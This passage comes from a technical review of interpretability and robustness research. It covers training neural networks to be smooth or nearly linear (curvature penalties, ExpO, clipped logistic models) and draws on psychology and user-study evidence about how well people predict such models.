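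s(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2)

When β is very large, this is practically ReLU. As β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Training adjusts β separately for each activation layer and adds this penalty to the error:

λ₁ · (sum of all β) + λ₂ · (sum of all log c)

Here c limits how much each batch-normalization layer, a standard component that rescales signals inside the network, can stretch distances. The penalty uses no training inputs, so it makes the network more linear everywhere, not just near the data. If the penalty reached zero, the whole network before the loss would be linear.

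On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the average normalized curvature from 271 to 70 but left the gradient about as long as before. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length cut the curvature further, to 25. Tests on attacked images show that straightness and flatness are different properties in real networks, as they were for the line and the zigzag. When attackers could move an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, the standard network classified 38% of images correctly, the low-curvature network 40%, and the low-curvature network with the gradient penalty 63%.

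Even with a curvature of 25, the linear approximation can become inaccurate after changes that are small to a person. By the rule above, the error can reach half of the largest predicted change after a step of 0.04, compared with 0.004 for the standard network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every value in one of these images by 1/255 is a step of about 0.22. The rule describes the worst direction, and the approximation can stay accurate over larger steps in others. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measured this in a network trained on handwritten digits. The approximation failed soonest along the directions to which the network responded most strongly, where it stayed accurate for steps of up to about 0.4, compared with about 1.2 along those to which the network responded least.

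### Tangents and neighbourhood fits

The methods above all use the tangent, the straight line whose slope is the gradient at the input, and a tangent can be a poor guide to changes of the size a person would make. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.1 · sin(40x)

which climbs steadily with a small ripple on top. Its slope is 5 at x = 0 and −3 at x = 0.08. From 0, the tangent predicts that raising x by 0.5 will raise the output by 2.5, but the output actually rises by 0.59. The line that best fits the function between 0 and 1 has a slope very close to 1 and predicts a rise of 0.5. A self-explaining network could report both gradients correctly and still give a person the wrong answer about a change of 0.5.

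Plumb and colleagues therefore designed ExpO (short for Explanation-based Optimization) to fit a line over a whole neighbourhood. For each training input x, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw m points x′ at random from a bell-shaped distribution around x.
2. Run the model on each point.
3. Fit the linear formula g that comes closest to these outputs, by least squares.
4. Compute the average squared gap between the model and g, multiply it by a weight γ, and add it to the training error.

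For each training input, training then minimizes

error at x + γ · (1/m) · [(f(x′₁) − g(x′₁))² + … + (f(x′ₘ) − g(x′ₘ))²]

If the outputs at −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 2 and 3, a line passes through all of them and the penalty is zero, as it would be for any straight line, however steep. If the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is flat at 2/3 and the penalty, which is the average squared gap from that line, is 0.22.

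Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and drew the training points with a standard deviation of 0.5. They then used LIME to explain the trained models on test inputs and measured the neighbourhood fidelity of its explanations. The table gives the results for six datasets, and lower scores mean a better fit. It leaves out the seventh because its data were already almost perfectly linear.

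| Dataset | Features | Normal training | ExpO | One-dimensional ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 7 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| House prices | 11 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Red wine quality | 11 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 |
| Music | 69 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Song release years | 90 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 |

The full method improved fidelity by 28% on the communities data, 41% on the music data, and more than half on the other four datasets. With a different explanation method, MAPLE, the smallest gains were slightly under 25%. For predicting death in hospital from hospital records, the fidelity score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.18 to 0.05. Less variation in a model's output can also improve fidelity, as with the zigzag, but it is unlikely to explain these gains, because prediction error on the regression datasets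 stayed about the same or fell. Generic smoothing was not enough, since standard penalties on large weights had no significant effect on fidelity.

Plumb and colleagues measured fidelity in neighbourhoods with a standard deviation of 0.1, narrower than those used in training, so their main results cover small changes. Halving an applicant's debt could be a much larger change. On the house-price data, though, fidelity worsened only slowly as they widened the test neighbourhood.

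ExpO can also make the formula more consistent across inputs. For five sample wines, the coefficient for sulphates ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 in the normally trained model, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 in the ExpO model. The ExpO coefficients for alcohol and acidity hardly changed either. A person could learn one approximate formula for all five wines, though a model that linear may have little advantage over ordinary linear regression. In a user study, people needed fewer steps to reach a target prediction with an ExpO model than with a normally trained one.

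The main drawback is the amount of computation the fit requires. With d features and m sample points, each training input takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations, plus m runs of the model. The number of points must be at least d, because a linear formula can match a smaller set exactly, which would make the penalty always zero. The number of operations grows at least as fast as d³, which is a million for 100 features and a trillion for a 10,000-pixel image.

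The one-dimensional version picks one feature at random, varies it alone and penalizes any departure from a line in that feature. The computation it needs grows only with m, and it halved the time per training step on the song data. But it can miss interactions between features. The function x₁ · x₂ is linear in each feature separately, so it incurs no penalty, yet the effect of x₁ depends entirely on x₂, and someone predicting the result of changing both at once could be badly wrong.

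Plumb and colleagues compared ExpO with a self-explaining network on a breast-cancer dataset. At about equal accuracy, LIME's explanations had a fidelity score of 0.0035 for the ExpO model and 0.013 for the self-explaining network. The self-explaining network's own coefficients scored 0.00003. For images, they switched to a smoothness penalty because people can't attach meaning to a change in a single pixel. This penalty, the average of (f(x′) − f(x))², discourages any change in the output.

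### Methods from 2025 and 2026

No single method has replaced these. For tables of data, Hammer and colleagues combine the form of a self-explaining network with a neighbourhood penalty like ExpO's. They give two reasons for avoiding the gradient: it often reflects noise at very small scales, and penalizing it requires differentiating twice. Their penalty is the average of

(f(x̃) − [w₀(x) + w(x) · x̃])²

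where w₀(x) and w(x) are the intercept and coefficients that the network produces at x, and x̃ is a nearby point. The network's own coefficients serve as the line, so the method avoids ExpO's costly fit. Each x̃ lies at a random position between x and a neighbouring training example.

In one test, the true function was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and its slopes at the chosen input were 0.67 and 0.90. Without the penalty, the network gave coefficients of −0.005 and 0.009 because it had put nearly all of the output into the intercept. With the penalty, it gave 0.66 and 0.91, with almost the same prediction error as before. On a harder synthetic task with abrupt steps, the average squared error of the coefficients was 0.13 with the penalty, 3.95 without it, and 3.20 for LIME applied to a standard network.

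For classification, however, Hammer and colleagues choose neighbours only from the same class, so the penalty doesn't cover the line between an input and examples of the other class. A refused applicant who asks what would get her accepted needs the formula to hold in that direction.

*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) leaves the network unchanged. For each new input, the method fits a linear model, giving the most weight to training examples for which the network predicts similar values, and uses that linear model to produce the output. When predicting cars' fuel economy, the method's error was 5.59, compared with 5.25 for the network and 10.81 for a single linear model. Each linear model reproduces the output exactly for the car it was fitted for. If the car's weight changes, however, the method fits a new linear model, and the old one may not predict the new output.

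Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that explicit penalties make training image networks about four times slower, and that a large learning rate has a similar effect on the trained network. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and large steps tend to settle where small changes to the weights have little effect. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this also lowers curvature with respect to the input. The researchers measured how far a small attack could turn the direction of the gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2. For a standard image network, a large learning rate reduced the average from 0.61 to 0.10, and an explicit penalty on the gradient's length gave 0.11.

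A steady gradient is of little use on its own. In another comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues, switching to a smoother activation after training reduced the same network's sensitivity to 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. They also found that large learning rates often don't stabilize explanations based on a transformer's attention weights, and can make them less stable.

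Other recent work changes where the linearity applies. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single weight on each connection with an adjustable curve. *KANs need curvature* (2026) penalizes the bending of each curve and proves that the total bending limits the curvature of the whole network, up to a constant factor. Like the penalty of Srinivas and colleagues, this penalty acts away from the training data. *FACE* (2025) encourages a classifier to respond linearly to concepts extracted from its internal activity instead of to pixels. A person can use this linear relationship only if they can recognize the concepts and judge how strongly each is present in an image.

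## What smoothness and linearity give a person who has to guess

Suppose a person has seen a model's outputs for some inputs and has to guess its output for another. A Lipschitz bound limits how wrong the guess can be. Near-linearity can limit it far more tightly if the person knows how the output changes with the input. Both limits follow from the definitions, but whether people can use them is a question for psychology. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people learn simple functions.

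### Guessing from one or two known outputs

Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, and let the new input lie a distance r from an input whose output the person knows. The output can have changed by at most L · r, so a person who guesses "the same as before" has

error ≤ L · r

No other guess has a smaller worst-case error, because the output could have moved in either direction. With L = 1 and r = 0.5, the error is at most 0.5.

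A person who also knows the slope can follow the straight line instead. Let β be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. At a distance t from the known input, the slope differs from the known slope by at most β · t. Adding up these differences from 0 to r gives the area of a triangle with base r and height β · r, so

error ≤ β · r² / 2

With β = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the straight-line limit is 0.0125, which is 1/40 of the Lipschitz limit. Halving the distance halves the Lipschitz limit but quarters the straight-line limit.

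This advantage disappears if the slope changes quickly. The straight-line limit is smaller than the limit for guessing "no change" only when r is less than 2L / β, which is 20 in this example. For the rippled function described earlier, x + 0.1 · sin(40x), L is 5 and β is 160, so the straight line has the better guarantee only for steps shorter than about 0.06. For the step of 0.5 tried there, guessing "no change" would have been more accurate than using the tangent.

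People rarely see a model's slopes, but they can guess an output by drawing a straight line through two known ones. If the two known inputs are a distance D apart, the error between them is at most β · D² / 8, which is 0.0125 when β is 0.1 and D is 1. For the same β and D, the limit rises to 0.0375 half a unit beyond either input and 0.1 a full unit beyond.

Knowing a second output also makes a Lipschitz bound more informative. Suppose L = 1 and two inputs are 1 apart. If both outputs are 0, the output halfway between could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. If the outputs are 0 and 0.8, the output must rise at nearly the maximum rate the bound allows, so it can vary little in between. A person who guesses the middle of the possible range will then be off by at most 0.1 anywhere between the two inputs.

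### How many examples a guarantee takes

A Lipschitz bound alone does very little to help a person predict a model with many input features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, distance means the largest change in any one feature, and L is 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the person needs an example within 0.1 of every possible input. Each example covers a box 0.2 wide along each feature, so it takes 5 examples to cover one feature, 5² = 25 for two, and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 for ten. Fewer examples would leave some input more than 0.1 from all of them. Two models that satisfy the bound could then give the same outputs on every example and still differ by more than 0.2 at that input, so no single guess would be within 0.1 of both.

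An L of 1 is already strict for this measure of distance, because the sizes of the ten slopes can total at most 1. Halving L reduces the number of examples to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. At L = 0.2, a single example at the centre is enough, but only because the output varies by at most 0.2 over the whole range of inputs, so the model hardly distinguishes one input from another.

A person needs only 11 examples to work out an exactly linear function of ten features, one for each coefficient and one for the intercept, as long as none of the examples is redundant. A nearly linear function is almost as easy to predict. If the ten slopes change by at most 0.1 in total per unit of distance, someone who knows the output and slopes at the centre can guess every other output to within 0.0125.

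These guarantees cover even the worst possible model, so a person can often guess well from far fewer examples than they require, especially if realistic inputs fill only a small part of the range.

### How predictable smooth functions look

Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions* (2015), considered the expected error instead of the worst case. They drew functions at random from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. A setting s controlled the smoothness. At s = 1 the functions are jagged everywhere and have no definite slope, at s = 2 they have a slope at every point, and at s = 3 the slope itself changes smoothly. Given n examples with noise of variance σ², the expected squared error of an ideal learner eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to

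(σ² / n)^((2s − 1) / 2s)

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the error when the smoothness s is 1 and cuts it to less than a third when s is 3. An example from a smoother function gives information about a wider range of inputs.

To test whether people share this preference for smoothness, Schulz and colleagues showed 47 participants scatter plots of 50 functions each, varying the smoothness, the noise and the number of points (from 10 to 50). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well they thought they could predict the output at a new, randomly chosen input. On average, the ratings correlated at 0.36 with smoothness and −0.24 with noise. People tended to rate a smooth but noisy function as more predictable than a jagged one with almost no noise.

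Participants never made a prediction, however, so the experiment measured how predictable the functions seemed, not how accurately people could predict them. The two can differ, since the ratings had almost no correlation with the number of points shown (0.06), although more points make predictions more accurate. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people who see only a few points may imagine a smoother function than the true one.

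The experiment also tested something slightly different from a Lipschitz constraint. The jagged functions have no finite Lipschitz constant, so moving from s = 1 to s = 2 is roughly like adding a Lipschitz bound. Moving from s = 2 to s = 3 is like limiting how fast the slope changes, and the correlation of 0.36 combines the two. All the functions also had the same typical spread of outputs, so the result doesn't show whether flattening a function alone makes it easier for people to predict.

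### Straight lines, especially rising ones

People seem to assume that similar inputs have similar outputs, even when they don't. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, summarizes a 1963 experiment by Carroll in which participants learned to match positions on one line with positions on another. They learned the pairs more efficiently when a continuous function related the two positions. When the pairs were random, participants still gave answers that varied continuously with the input. A model with a low Lipschitz constant would fit this assumption.

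People also expect straight lines. In 1974 Brehmer reported five experiments with 140 students. According to Holzworth's summary, a rising line came to participants' minds most readily, then a falling line, then a curve. They learned rising lines fastest, then falling lines, then curves, and their spoken reports showed that they tried them in the same order.

Schulz and colleagues cite this work for the claim that people learn functions that change direction more easily than functions that only rise or only fall. This appears to be a slip. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) cites the same work for the opposite finding, that functions that only rise or only fall are easier to learn, which agrees with Holzworth's summary. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (Jagadish, Thalmann and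 colleagues, 2025) lists this finding among five well-established results.

The differences in accuracy can be large. In one experiment that Lucas and colleagues review, participants' average error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic curve and 0.68 for a repeating wave. In another, it was 0.15 for a line and 0.39 for an S-shaped logistic curve, although the logistic curve is smooth and always rises. Many classifiers use a logistic curve to turn a score into a probability, so a person who has to guess the probability has to predict the harder shape, even if the score is linear in the inputs.

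The direction of a slope affects how well people learn to predict, but neither constraint depends on it. A line with a slope of −1 has the same Lipschitz constant as a line with a slope of 1, and is just as linear. But in a 1973 study of tasks with two inputs, which Holzworth also summarizes, Schmitt found little or no evidence that people learned when both inputs lowered the output. In the same year, Muchinsky had participants predict loan applicants' credit scores from their monthly debt and number of creditors. They did better when the scores rose with these inputs, although one would expect applicants with more creditors to have lower scores.

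This expectation can override what people have seen. In an experiment described by Lucas and colleagues, each participant learned a function from the previous participant's answers. The chains began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. Whatever the start, later participants' answers tended to settle on a rising line with a slope of one, because errors along the chain consistently drifted towards the function people expected.

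León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, tested how much of this bias comes from forgetting. Their 322 participants saw 40 examples from a line, a quadratic curve or a wave, then predicted 40 outputs beyond the range of the examples. One group could see all the examples on a scatter plot throughout. For the others, each example disappeared after they responded to it. The average error was 0.10 with the examples in view and 0.19 without them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without them, people who had seen a line with a slope of 0.7 tended to continue it with a slope closer to 1.

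Across all the groups, the average error was 0.11 for the line, 0.14 for the quadratic curve and 0.24 for the wave. The wave ran between 0.2 and 0.8, so a person who answered 0.5 every time would have had an average error of about 0.19. Many participants would have done better to ignore the pattern and give that answer. For participants who could see all the examples, the regression that León Villagrá and colleagues fitted to the errors implies an error of roughly 0.16 for the wave, slightly better than the constant guess. People who use a model from day to day usually have to rely on memory, as some of the groups did.

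Jagadish and colleagues offer an explanation for the preference. They had a language model generate about 10,000 realistic prediction problems with one input, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they consume. About 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the linear ones were increasing. A neural network trained on these problems did better on rising lines than falling ones and especially badly on periodic relationships, as people do. If people also learn their expectations from everyday relationships, then the more a model behaves like those relationships, the better people will predict it.

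### Jagged patterns that people can still predict

When several curves fit the same data, people tend to choose a simple one. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) showed participants five points and seven curves that passed through them, and collected 200 rankings over four such sets. The curve that scored best on a standard statistical criterion came first in 37% of the rankings. The true function and two curves simpler than the best-scoring one each came first in 15% to 18%, and the three more complex curves shared the rest.

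A pattern can be simple without being smooth. Wilson and colleagues also asked 40 people to continue a sawtooth, which climbs steadily and then drops instantly, and a staircase of flat steps. Both patterns jump, so neither has a finite Lipschitz constant. Some participants still continued them sensibly, while a standard smooth statistical model captured little of the staircase. The zigzag described earlier also stops being hard to predict once a person notices that it repeats.

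Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues argue in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016) that people understand complicated functions by breaking them into familiar parts. The researchers built functions by adding or multiplying up to three components: a line, a repeating wave and a smooth curve of no particular shape. A line plus a wave, for example, gives a wave that climbs. When 52 participants chose among three ways of continuing such functions, they picked the one built from these parts 69% of the time. Separately, 50 participants rated such functions as more predictable than others that were similar on several statistical measures.

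This preference may come partly from people seeing structure that isn't there. When another 65 participants chose between two continuations of functions that had not been built from these parts, they still chose the continuation built from them 68% of the time. But the parts also help people make predictions. Schulz (2018), in *Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”*, reports that participants who had to predict outputs one at a time learned functions built from familiar parts more easily, and more readily noticed when the experimenters had swapped some of the points. This suggests that a recognizable pattern can help people notice an output that is out of place, which a person looking for a model's failures needs to do.

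A near-linearity constraint would remove waves from a model, including waves that a person could have learned. How much this reduces predictability depends on whether the person would have seen the pattern. People often would with one input and a scatter plot, but León Villagrá's participants did poorly when they had to remember the points.

People can also learn a function as several separate lines, much as a locally linear model has a different formula in each region. Lucas and colleagues cite a study of firefighters who had learned two relationships between wind, slope and the spread of a fire, one for ordinary forest fires and one for fires that crews light deliberately to limit later damage. In other experiments, people treated data as a mixture of several lines even though a single curve would have fitted. In such cases, a person can use a label or a visible feature to choose the right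 line. The linear pieces of a neural network have no such labels, and there may be an enormous number of them.

Even if a model is smooth, people may not make full use of its smoothness. In other experiments by Schulz, participants searched for the highest-scoring squares on a grid where neighbouring squares had similar scores. The statistical model that best fitted their choices assumed less smoothness than the grid had. Schulz's simulations suggest that this caution often helps, since assuming too much smoothness did more lasting harm than assuming too little. A person who knew a model's Lipschitz constant would have less need for such caution, but these experiments did not test the effect of telling people how smooth the grid was.

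### Several inputs at once

People can learn a linear rule with a few inputs quite well by watching. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, which Holzworth summarizes, 57 participants predicted a number from three inputs over 200 rounds. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.73 with the answers, compared with 0.83 for the best possible predictions. The ideal weights on the inputs were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and participants' weights averaged about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, so they ranked the inputs correctly but weighted them too equally. In a 1974 experiment by Sheets and Miller, 80 participants learned linear relationships better than U-shaped ones in tasks with several inputs.

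People can confuse inputs that change together even when the model is linear. Armelius and Armelius found in 1974 that participants weighted each input by its correlation with the output and did not allow for the correlations between inputs. Suppose a model's output depends only on income, and income has a correlation of 0.8 with savings. Savings will then have the same correlation with the output. A person who has watched the model would do fairly well at forward simulation, because income and savings usually move together. But in counterfactual simulation, the person would wrongly expect a change in savings alone to change the output.

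Describing a rule to people can work better than showing them examples. In a 1973 experiment with 30 students, Hammond, Summers and Deane found that seeing the correct answer after every round was unnecessary for improvement and impeded it, compared with receiving information about how the task worked. The same year, Earle found that people could learn a rising linear rule from examples but could use falling and U-shaped rules only after another person described them. A nearly linear model has an advantage here because an engineer can describe it with a short list of weights.

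These experiments used far fewer inputs than image and language models receive. Jagadish and colleagues note that much of the research on function learning uses a single input, and studies with more typically use two or three. Participants could also see every input and tell how much it had changed. A linear function of a 10,000-pixel image has 10,001 numbers to learn, and nobody could remember them all or judge by eye how much each pixel had changed. The psychological evidence therefore applies most directly to models with a few meaningful features, such as those that score loan applicants.

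## Studies in which people predicted linear or linearized models

In most research on function learning, people infer a function from examples, but in experiments with machine-learning models, researchers usually show participants the model's weights or an explanation of its output. Participants may then predict the model well because it is linear, because it has few features, or because of the information they were shown. Few experiments vary linearity while keeping the other two the same.

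### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them three classifiers to work through step by step: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network with three nodes per layer. The researchers trained all three on synthetic data with two, three or five features, so participants could not use outside knowledge. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

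Participants first worked out the model's answer for a given input, a task called forward simulation. For the logistic regression, a worksheet told them to multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The answer was "yes" if this number was at least 0.5. The researchers then changed one feature and asked for the new answer, a task called counterfactual simulation. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Half of the changes flipped the answer, so someone who always answered "no change" would have been right half the time.

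| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The gap in participants' accuracy between the logistic regression and the neural network could be due to chance on the original inputs, but it was too large for that on the changed inputs. There, participants' predictions of the network were not clearly better than guessing.

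Linearity is a plausible reason for the difference. One worksheet gave the first of five features a weight of 0.2, so raising that feature by 10 adds 2 to the total, whatever the other features are. Participants had no such shortcut for the network. In an example from the paper, lowering one feature from −85 to −89 changes the numbers in the network's first layer, but all three nodes in the next layer stay off, so the output doesn't change. The network is flat around this input, with a local Lipschitz constant of zero, but a participant could discover this only by checking the nodes.

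Participants did best with the decision tree, which satisfies neither constraint because its output jumps from one answer to the other. People may find it easier to follow a flow chart than to multiply and add decimals.

Slack and colleagues tried to measure this difficulty by counting the operations a computer performs to run the model. In one of their decision trees, one input took 17 operations and another took 32. Participants took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy fell clearly only for the decision trees, perhaps because the counts varied less for the other two models. Some people spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations.

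If the difficulty of working through a network by hand depends on the number of operations, neither constraint makes it easier. Spectral normalization and penalties on non-linearity change the values of the weights but not their number. Near-linearity could still help if a network came so close to a short linear formula that people could use the formula instead.

### Replacing the sigmoid with a clipped line

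Logistic regression is linear until its last step, which uses an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid to turn the weighted sum of the features into a probability. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, argue that this step makes the weights hard to use. In their example, a model gives Alice a risk of 10% and Bob a risk of 25%, and 50% or more counts as high. Both want to know what will happen if a feature with a weight of 1.61 rises by one unit. The rise adds 1.61 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by about 5.

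- Alice's odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.556, which is a risk of 0.556 / 1.556, or 36%.
- Bob's odds are 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.333. Multiplying by 5 gives 1.667, which is a risk of 1.667 / 2.667, or 62.5%.

The same change adds 26 percentage points to Alice's risk and 37.5 to Bob's, and only Bob becomes high-risk. Neither could have seen this from the weight without doing the calculation.

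They could not have learned this from a Lipschitz bound either. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so a one-unit rise in this feature can add at most 1.61 / 4, or about 40 percentage points. Under that limit, Alice could just reach 50% and Bob could reach 65%, so the bound doesn't rule out a high risk for either.

Dervovic and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line that they clip at 0 and 1:

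risk = 1/2 + total / 5.2, but never below 0 or above 1

The total is the same weighted sum as before, including the intercept. They call the result a linearized additive model, and prove that no other function made of three straight pieces comes closer to the sigmoid in squared error. The conversion needs no retraining and barely affects accuracy. A one-unit rise in the feature now adds 1.61 / 5.2, or 31 percentage points, for everyone whose risk stays between the limits. Starting from 10% and 25%, Alice would move to 41% and Bob to 56%. (Strictly, the clipped line also changes their starting risks, to 8% and 29%, so they would end at 39% and 60%. Only Bob becomes high-risk in either case.)

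The straight-line rule fails where the original model gives a risk below 7% or above 93%. There the clipped model gives exactly 0 or 1, and a small change to a feature may have no effect. When Dervovic and colleagues clipped two more elaborate models of consumer loans, about 80% of the outputs were exactly 0 or 1. A person predicting such a model has to know whether the input falls where the output stays at 0 or 1 before using the weights.

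To test whether the clipped line helps people, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own bank, JPMorgan Chase. They analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the training examples and answered enough of the questions. Each of six scenarios showed two models with two features each, a logistic regression and its clipped version, without identifying their types. Participants saw the weights, an input, both outputs and a change to one feature. For each model, they had to say whether the output would rise or fall and whether it would change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "don't know" about the size.

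Participants judged the size of the change correctly more often for the clipped model, by 23 to 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the logistic regression, "don't know" was the most common response and correct answers were the least common, even though the participants worked with such models professionally. Participants also judged the direction correctly more often for the clipped model, by 3 to 16 points.

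This is the most direct evidence that linearity helps people predict a model's output. Both models used the same features and inputs, their weights differed only by a constant factor, and participants saw both sets of weights. The clipped model's Lipschitz constant was also about 23% lower, but participants could not have used a tighter upper bound on the change to work out which of the four sizes was right.

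Linearity should have made little difference to predictions of direction, because the sign of the weight determines the direction equally well in both models. The small gain on direction may have come from the order of the questionnaire, which always listed the clipped model first, if participants put less care into the second. Whatever caused that gain could also explain part of the gap on size, though probably not most of it.

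The experiment tested counterfactual simulation with the original output in view, so it does not show that people could predict a clipped model's output without seeing the original. It also covered only the last step of a two-feature model. Neural-network classifiers usually end with a sigmoid or a similar function, and some researchers make only the scores before that step nearly linear. For example, when Plumb and colleagues trained a network to predict deaths in hospital, they fitted their linear explanations to those scores, so anyone who wanted the probability would still face Alice and Bob's problem.

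### Steering a nearly linear network

Plumb and colleagues also ran an experiment with a network they had trained to be nearly linear, using their ExpO method. They recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded six who had probably clicked at random in at least one round. The remaining 54 saw two networks that predicted house prices, one trained with ExpO and one trained normally, and started from the same house with each.

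Participants had to raise each network's predicted price into a target range. At each step, they changed one feature by a fixed amount. The screen then showed the new price and a new explanation from LIME, which estimated how much each feature would move the price. The researchers hid the features' names so that participants could not use what they knew about houses. They also arranged the buttons so that "+" should always raise the price by the amount shown.

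Participants took 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one. Of the 54 participants, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, and 11 found the normal network's more useful. When asked which network's price changes were closer to what they expected, 26 chose the ExpO network and 11 chose the normal one. In the paper's illustration of the normal network, a participant pressed "+" for one item and the price fell.

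Participants never had to state a price in advance, so the question about expectations is the closest the study came to measuring prediction. They also didn't need to understand the network to finish in fewer steps. Plumb and colleagues wrote a simple program that chose features using only LIME's estimates, and it too finished sooner with the ExpO network. Human participants needed about as many steps in the fifth round as in the first, so they probably read the estimates afresh each time instead of learning how the network behaved. The experiment shows that explanations of a nearly linear network are more accurate guides to changing its output, but not that people could predict the network without them.

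Participants may also have needed fewer presses with the ExpO network partly because each press changed the price more. Plumb and colleagues report LIME's estimates for five houses, though these may come from different networks than those in the user study. The largest estimated effect of a single feature averaged 0.46 for the ExpO network and 0.33 for the normal one. Large steps could help in the normal network too. Some participants preferred it because it reached the goal quickly, and Plumb and colleagues think its price sometimes jumped into the target range by luck.

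### Linear models with many features

A linear model can be as hard to predict as a complicated one if it has enough features. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants in an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could simulate a linear model of property prices with two features but not one with eight. In the paper's own study, 173 people predicted whether a classifier would label a hotel review as genuine or fake. One classifier was a logistic regression with many more features, one for each word in its vocabulary, and the other was based on BERT, a neural language model.

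The task suits a test of prediction because people are only about 60% accurate at it themselves, so they gain little by giving the answer they think is right. After each guess, participants edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence and watched its output change as they typed. Across the 30 reviews, they saw outputs for about 225 versions of the text. Some groups also saw explanations while editing the 20 training reviews, but not the other ten.

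Even after this practice, people guessed the linear classifier's label correctly only 53% of the time, when chance was 50%. When they saw the words' weights during training, they were right 54.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. For BERT, people with no explanations were right 57% of the time. Neither classifier was clearly easier to predict, so linearity gave people no visible advantage.

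The weights did help people change the output. On the reviews without explanations, people who had trained with the linear classifier's weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for people who had not. Arora and colleagues also trained a second linear classifier to imitate BERT's labels, which it matched on 88% of reviews, and this classifier helped people even more. Participants who saw its weights and its 20 strongest words for each label during training later flipped 32% of BERT's labels, compared with 12% for people with no explanations, but they were no better at guessing the labels beforehand.

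These results suggest that a linear approximation can help people with counterfactual tasks even when they can't do forward simulation. A person needs to know only a few influential words to push the output in a given direction, but has to add up the effects of every word in the review to predict the label.

The number of features also matters when two models are equally linear. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) studied the last layer of an image classifier, which scores each class by adding up weighted features. The features are patterns that the earlier layers detect, such as a feathery texture. A standard dense last layer uses all 2,048 features for every class. For the same network, they also fitted a sparse last layer that used an average of 39 features per class.

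Wong and colleagues tested both the sparse and the dense layer with people on Mechanical Turk. They showed participants five features, chosen at random from those with the largest weights for a class whose name was hidden. Each feature appeared as a picture with its weight below it. Participants then picked which of three photographs they thought the classifier would score highest for that class. Five people did each of the 2,000 tasks, and the researchers combined their answers by a vote that counted confident answers more heavily. The combined answers were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense layer, compared with 33% for guessing at random.

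Participants could not do well by recognizing objects, because they didn't know which class the classifier was scoring. Even when the photograph with the highest score belonged to a different class, their combined answers were right 57% of the time with the sparse layer and 31% with the dense one.

Both last layers are linear, so the gap is evidence about the effect of sparsity, not linearity. Much of the gap may arise because five pictures reveal less about a dense layer than about a sparse one. In a separate test, Wong and colleagues limited each layer to its ten strongest features. The sparse layer's accuracy fell from 60% to 46%, and the dense layer's from 61% to 29%. A person who sees only a few features of a dense layer is therefore missing most of what determines its score.

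The experiment is also evidence about robust networks, because Wong and colleagues had used adversarial training on the network that both layers shared. They chose this network because pictures of its features are easier to understand. People did little better than chance with the dense layer, but there was no normally trained network for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

Sparse layers also made the effects of edits easier to predict. For sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews, the researchers listed the words that most raised or lowered each feature. Replacing a word from one list with one from the opposite list flipped the label 73% of the time with a sparse layer and 52% with a dense one. A computer chose the replacements, so this measures how informative the lists were rather than how well people used them.

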